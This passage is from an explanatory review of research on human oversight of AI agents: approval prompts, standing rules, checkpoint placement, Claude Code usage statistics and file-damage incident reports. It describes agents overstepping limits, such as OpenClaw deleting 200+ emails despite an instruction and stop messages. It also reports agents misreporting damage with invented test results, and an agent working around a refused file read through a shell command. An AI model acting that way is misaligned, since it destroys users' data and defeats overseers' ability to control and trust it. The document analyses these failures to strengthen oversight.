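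Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. For example, one rule for all spending had to cover both a $35 airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass they hadn't. The "never" rules stopped 31 cases of overreach but also blocked 11 required actions. Still, people often chose "ask" even when their opinions were consistent. In 22 cases, a participant had wanted the assistant to act automatically in both examples of a type, or never to act in either. Participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases.

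Narrower rules might settle more decisions. "Ask before spending money" doesn't settle whether to buy the ticket, while "Never buy a non-refundable ticket for more than $650" gives the assistant a definite limit. Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests they would get if they chose "ask". After several similar approvals, the assistant could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, for the user to confirm.

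A real product would also need software to match each tool with the right rule. Yan set the matches by hand for the experiment and tested an AI classifier separately. In a simulation of "never" rules, the classifier failed to block 14% of the tools that the rules should have covered and blocked 4% that they shouldn't have.

The standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably reduce the total time. Setting the four rules took about 31 seconds and answering prompts took another 98, compared with 142 seconds for approving everything. If a second day went the same way, the user would save about 44 seconds because the rules would already be in place.

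The groups were not fully random. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but the group with standing rules was short of participants, so Yan recruited 19 more people for that group alone, bringing it to 35. When Yan repeated the analysis without these 19, the difference from approving each action was 25 points, so they didn't create the result. But that analysis had only 16 of its 94 people in the group with standing rules, which is surprisingly few if the program gave each design an equal chance. Some people may have quit while setting their rules, and those who finished might not be typical.

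The money, messages and files were also imaginary. People might approve a $25 lounge pass more readily when the money isn't their own.

### Where to place checks in a long task

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied how often an agent should stop for the user to check its work during a task with many steps. If the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo a lot of work after an early mistake, but the agent saves the user little effort if they have to check every step.

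Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When a result looked wrong, participants usually checked the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest. The researchers then modeled this sequence to find the checkpoints that minimize expected total time.

Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is correct and will next check at step *j*. The expected time from *i* to the end of the task is

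*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C*(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) · *V*(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of *F*(*i*, *m*) · [*D*(*i*, *m*) + *K*(*m*) + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The terms are:

- *C*(*j*), the time the user needs to check the result at step *j*;
- *P*(*i*, *j*), the chance that every step since *i* is correct, found by multiplying the steps' chances of success;
- *V*(*j*), the lowest expected time from *j* onward, using the best choice of later checks;
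- *F*(*i*, *m*), the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*;
- *D*(*i*, *m*), the time the user needs to look through the steps after *i* and find the mistake at *m*;
- *K*(*m*), the time the user needs to explain the correction;
- *R*(*m*, *j*), the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*.

The final step always has a check, so the program starts there and works backwards, finding the best next checkpoint from each earlier step. In one example from the paper, the agent's chances of success on five steps are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. After the user has confirmed step 1, the best schedule checks steps 2, 3 and 5.

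A simpler calculation shows how the value of an extra check depends on the agent's reliability. Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes 2.4 steps on average, ignoring any mistakes it makes while redoing them. Adding a check after step five lowers this to 1.4 steps and saves about 19 seconds, so a check that takes the user eight seconds is worthwhile. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the same check isn't worthwhile because it saves less than five seconds.

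Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. They did each kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule of checks and once with only a final check. The agent made a planted mistake in each of these runs, and each participant also did one run without a mistake.

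| | Change in time with the model's schedule |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 13.5% less (229 seconds instead of 265) |
| Mistake early in the task | About 29% less |
| Mistake in the middle | About 2% less |
| Mistake late in the task | 4.5% more |

The average saving depended heavily on early mistakes, because catching those avoids the most repeated work. In a run with no mistakes, the extra checks would presumably only add time. The settings also implied that the agent would finish only about a third of runs without an error, in line with benchmark results from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. A more reliable agent should need fewer checks.

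Participants spent 78% of the time waiting for the agent, so most of the reduction came from the agent repeating less work rather than from less effort by the user. A person who did other work while the agent ran might not get the same benefit. If they were in a meeting when the agent reached its first check, the agent could be idle for an hour. A card would let them answer later, but the task would still take longer than with only a final check.

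Even so, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the model's schedule, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference. Most participants disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, although they had no other task to return to.

The model's main weakness for human oversight is that it considers only time and assumes the user recognises a mistake at every check. In the researchers' preliminary study, people missed an existing error in five of 40 runs. The model could also leave out a check before a non-refundable purchase if the agent rarely got that step wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions account for more than time and require checks before high-stakes actions. For the travel assistant, the model could help place an early check on the date, but the payment would still need its own prompt.

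### What the experiments varied and measured

The headline percentages in these studies measure different things.

| Study | What differed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The form and timing of a warning | Noticing, from a later questionnaire |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | The content and layout of the agent's record | Correct judgements, time and confidence |
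| Anthropic | Who reviewed the command, and how many prompts came before it | Stopping a dangerous command |
| Yan | Who made the decision, and when | Stopping overreach, completing required actions, prompts and time |
| Zhou and colleagues | The number and timing of checks | Total time and preference |

Only Li and colleagues (first row) compared forms of interruption, and their dialog required people to acknowledge a warning rather than allow or deny an action. None of the five studies showed the same held request to some people as a card and to others as a dialog. The studies therefore can't establish whether a user is more likely to spot the wrong date in a dialog that interrupts them while they're writing a letter or in a card they open after finishing it.

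Researchers could test this by having people do their own work for an hour while an agent occasionally asks to buy something with money they would otherwise keep. Most of the proposed purchases would need to be correct. The researchers would need to count the wrong purchases people stopped, the correct ones they refused, and the requests that expired before anyone answered.

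## Evidence from deployed agents: usage logs, incident reports and interviews

Most participants in those experiments had little to lose if they approved something harmful. Users of a deployed agent work on their own files, and the developer's logs show which actions these users allowed. Interviews and incident reports add some of what the logs leave out.

### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code in August 2026, when it announced the change of default to auto mode.

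| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Users who have ever turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Terminal users who have written a standing rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts off | 25% |

The approval rate can't establish that many users click through prompts by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of this and may well be right. Suppose 2% of requests are bad. A careful user who refuses 90% of the bad requests and 1% of the good ones approves 97.2% overall. A user who refuses 3% of requests at random, without reading any, approves 97% but stops only about 3% of the bad ones.

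Anthropic had earlier reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, took this as an admission that the human in the loop isn't working as designed. Refusals have since fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have started proposing fewer bad commands, or the people who refused most often may have moved to another mode.

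The 62% figure needs similar care because it counts anyone who has ever clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, even once for a command that only lists files. The share of sessions that start with prompts off is a better guide to how much work goes unreviewed, although users can also turn prompts off mid-session.

Many standing rules allow more than the users who wrote them may realise. According to Anthropic, 5% of active terminal users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows any program written in a language such as Python. These two groups make up nearly all of the 49.5% who have written a rule. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so the narrower-looking rule permits nearly as much as the first. In June 2026, the share of users with a standing rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five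 weeks. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

### Whether plans get more scrutiny

Users reject plans 13 times as often as single requests. Anthropic suggests that users examine plans more closely, which would be a good argument for plan review, but plans also contain more to object to. If users object to 3% of individual choices, a plan with 16 choices has a 39% chance of including at least one they dislike. Anthropic's figures could therefore arise even if users examine plans and single requests equally closely.

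Users may also reject a plan only because they want a different one. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers described going over a plan with the agent several times, asking why it needed two classes or why it had arranged the folders in a certain way. They did this early because a plan is easier to change than finished code. A developer who sends back three drafts and accepts the fourth has rejected 75% of the plans without necessarily preventing any harm.

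The interviews do suggest that people read plans, since they negotiate over them. Yocco's target was for users to accept more than 85% of plans unchanged, but Claude Code's users accept at most 61%. A team that followed his target might conclude that its plans were bad, even though users were negotiating changes, which is the purpose of a plan review.

An agent can depart from its plan after a user approves it, or carry out a harmless-sounding step in a harmful way. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work. One developer looked at the plan, commented on anything he disliked and didn't care what the agent did in between. Approving a plan therefore shouldn't release a hold on a permanent deletion.

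### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. For example, overwriting a scratch file would score 0, and deleting rows from a live database would score 7. The model separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

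Serious harm (a severity score of 7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates differed at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, though, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) profiles engineers at three of Anthropic's customers. One normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to such systems. Another switches out of auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. If users keep their riskiest work for manual approval, those sessions will contain more serious harm even if people and the automated check are equally good at stopping it.

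Some differences could instead make the comparison understate auto mode's advantage. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto-mode sessions involve more actions, each session has more opportunities for harm.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then turn up in about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions per 100,000, so auto mode would have the higher rate overall despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags each kind of session.

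Anthropic also does not say whether users in the manual sessions had seen a prompt for the harmful action. A user on manual approval with a standing rule that allows every Python program could never get the chance to refuse. In that case, the fault lies with the rule rather than with how the user reads prompts.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode reduces harm, though it does count against the idea that manual approval is safe simply because a person is involved.

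Customers' figures on blocked actions are also hard to interpret. At Gusto, one of the companies Vorwerck profiles, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included an action that auto mode had blocked. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the check works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

Independent critics tend to accept that approval fatigue is real but disagree about the remedy. The programmer Simon Willison thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and he would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls for better support for human reviewers, including friction at well-chosen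 points, training to recognise fatigue, and rotation between reviewers. The paper bases these proposals on earlier research and doesn't test them on agents.

### How supervision changes with experience

People approve fewer individual actions as they get used to an agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also stop the agent mid-task more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.

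Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes these users less favourably, saying they give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The logs don't show which account is right, because they don't record whether users were watching during the 91% of turns in which they didn't intervene.

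People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or supply missing technical information (32%), or to stop it when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic's analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These people may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

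Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examines how people supervise Claude Code. Jellyfish is an outside company that analyses software teams' work. The study classes supervision as low when a person is active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of turns among the shortest nine-tenths and in 83% among the longest thousandth. Some of that increase is arithmetic, because three minutes of typing is 30% of a ten-minute turn but 3% of a 100-minute one. Jellyfish also couldn't distinguish users who stopped the agent from those who gave it more information. None of these figures measures how people supervise other companies' agents.

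In the logs, when Claude Code stopped on its own initiative, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) and obtain a password or other access (12%). Only 11% of these stops were to get approval for an action, so a card with just Allow and Deny would suit about one stop in nine. The rest need a list of options or a text box.

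Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other developers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, in 500 actions an agent would attempt four irreversible ones, few enough for a user to read each approval request carefully. But Claude classified the actions without access to the whole task, so it may have lacked information such as whether a backup existed.

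### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had told it to suggest messages to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, and it deleted the emails after she connected it to her main inbox.

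Yue sent the agent messages ordering it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer where it was working. She posted screenshots of the messages, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as "frantically pleading".

According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the failure happened during compaction, when a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can process. Dataconomy reports that the size of the inbox triggered the process that removed Yue's safety constraint. These accounts rely on Yue's posts.

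Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and evidently the harness let the agent delete mail whether or not that text was still in its context. If the harness had required a button press before any deletion, the mail would have stayed even if compaction had removed the instruction. Better wording on a card or a more noticeable dialog would have made no difference, because the agent didn't ask for approval.

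The weeks of good behaviour were poor evidence for the same reason. If the test inbox was too small to cause compaction, the trial did not test whether the instruction would survive it. A user who removes a hold because an agent has behaved well on small jobs risks the same failure on a larger one.

Yue's messages to stop had a similar weakness, since they worked only if the agent read and obeyed them. A pause button that acts on the harness avoids this, but the user needs it on their phone as well as on the computer running the agent. A cap of 20 deletions before the next approval would also have cut the number of emails she lost by about 90%.

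### Reports of damaged files

Yue's case is one of many in which an agent didn't follow an instruction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and 11 other products for the rest.

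In 56 of the reports, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. It ignored an instruction that was still available in 38 of these and lost one through compaction in 28, with some reports involving both. A model that follows instructions more reliably could help with the first problem but not the second, because the harness has removed the text.

Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports.

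| Problem with user review | Reports |
|---|---|
| The user had approved actions automatically | 80 |
| The prompt didn't give the user enough information | 31 |

Six reports fall into both rows. The 80 with automatic approval are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. This similarity doesn't show that prompts make no difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, and 83 of them describe a weakness that hadn't been shown to cause harm. The reports also leave out the most relevant cases, in which someone refused a dangerous command and so had no damage to report.

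The uninformative prompts showed commands without their effects. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt displayed a shell script that checked for the file, made the edit and searched the result, and it included an option to stop asking about the editing command. Another prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, runs whatever the file contains.

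A bad prompt can also lead users to turn off protection they later need. One person disabled Cursor's delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A permission covering only the duplicates would have prevented this.

The reports also show why an ambient signal shouldn't depend on the agent's own account. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account, such as invented test results, another 11% of the time. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A status line should instead use the harness's or operating system's record of which files changed.

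Where the outcome was known, 40% of the reported harm was at least partly permanent, 29% took considerable work to repair, and 31% was easy to undo. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's sample, in which 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, because people are more likely to report a loss they can't repair. The reports also show that ordinary file operations can do permanent damage. For example, a programmer may lose a day's work when a file is overwritten and no earlier version was saved.

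Zhong and colleagues respond with YoloFS, a system that lets an agent's commands run but holds back their effects. The agent works on what looks like the real set of files, while YoloFS keeps every change separate. The user reviews the changes at the end and accepts or discards them. YoloFS asks the user during the task only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a private login key, and the question names the file. In 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer answers from the user than the existing safeguards and had the same 99% success rate.

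In another 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. The changes in the other three looked consistent with the task, so they stayed in the queue, where only the user's review could catch them. YoloFS covers only changes to files, so it can't recall an email or undo the disclosure of a password to the agent's developer.

### When people look closely and what they skip

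For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people how they deal with permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and surveyed another group of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How respondents say they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
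| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They take more care if the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| They take more care if the request is unexpected | 63.6% |
| They take more care at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Most respondents therefore say they sort requests themselves, paying more attention to deletions and unexpected requests (fourth and fifth rows). Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more willing when the request had clear limits. A majority would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full control of the computer (56.1%), but only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether.

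This is roughly the order the urgency-by-reversibility grid would suggest, except that reading isn't always harmless. An agent that reads a private message or a password may pass it on, and nobody can undo that. A grid for permissions should put access to secrets in the bottom row even if the agent doesn't change anything.

People can drop all of these habits under a deadline. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided to read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much to read.

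The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put most of their effort into planning and into checking the finished work. They rarely watched the agent as it ran, partly because they gave it small tasks that ended quickly. When they suspected trouble, it was often because a run had taken unusually long. An ambient signal could help by showing how long the agent has been working compared with similar jobs.

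The developers also took shortcuts when they checked the work afterwards. Several accepted code if it passed its tests, although an agent may have written both the code and the tests. Others skimmed a summary of the changes. How much they checked depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

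Salerno and colleagues found that people look harder at requests they don't recognise, while Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers trusted an agent more when it used a programming language or library they didn't know. Both findings can be true, though they seem to conflict. A person needs some expertise to judge whether a request is safe, but not to notice that it is odd. A prompt about an unfamiliar tool is therefore a good place for a button that forwards the request to someone who knows the tool.

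### What people say and what the logs show

The surveys and logs describe different people, and Salerno's respondents use several products. They can still be compared roughly.

| Topic | What people say | What Claude Code's logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Individual requests | 47.7% read them carefully | Users approve 97% |
| Blanket permission | 22.4% refuse it and prefer to be asked | 62% have used bypass mode or "don't ask again" for shell commands |
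| Stepping in | 69.2% interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | Users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns |
| Change over time | 33.6% have become less careful with requests | Sessions without manual approval rise from about 20% to over 40% with experience |

The findings in each row are compatible. A person who reads every request may approve nearly all of them because nearly all are fine. The 22.4% who refuse blanket permission could belong to the 38% of Claude Code users who have never turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Someone who interrupts in one turn out of twenty can truthfully say that they interrupt when necessary.

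The figures for careful reading are the hardest to believe. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, but 70.1% said in a separate question that they paid close attention to permissions. Some may pay attention to which permissions are active without reading each prompt, but others may be describing how they think they should behave. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which suggests that careful reading is less common than people report or less effective than they believe.

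The survey may also overrepresent people who care about the subject. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts and online groups for software developers. People who approve everything without thinking are less likely to spend ten minutes answering questions about permissions.

A developer could narrow the gap with records it probably already has. If half of all approvals came within a second of the prompt appearing, the users who gave them could not have read a long command. The developer could also check how often users later undo actions they approved. Quick approval of a familiar command can still be a good decision, so the developer would need to break down response times by type of action.

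### What people ask of permission prompts

When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners what they wanted changed, 57.9% chose lasting records of what the agent had done, 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access, and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed. One respondent said that limiting the agent to chosen folders and tools would remove the need to pay constant attention. These practitioners wanted ways to manage with fewer prompts at least as much as they wanted better prompts.

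More information won't help if it only adds to what people already skip. A log of 2,000 file operations satisfies the request for a record, but a user looking for the one deletion outside the project needs that deletion listed at the top. The same applies to prompts. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether and how an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions get stronger warnings or an extra confirmation. Interviewees already considered reversibility. One was wary of deletions and relied on backups and saved versions to recover from mistakes.

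The researchers also warn against software that learns permissions from past approvals, because a user who approved the same request 40 times may have done so only because they were tired or running late. The software could instead propose a standing rule for the user to confirm and show which actions from the past week the rule would have covered.

An agent's response to a refusal can also be hard to interpret. One interviewee turned down several of Codex's requests while fixing a fault. After a while, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Both are plausible, and in some of the file-damage reports, an agent that couldn't read a file with its usual tool read it through a shell command instead.

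Salerno and colleagues want prompts to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach, as the last two buttons on the card for the old mail do. To rule out any use of a password, the harness would have to block every command from reading the password file.
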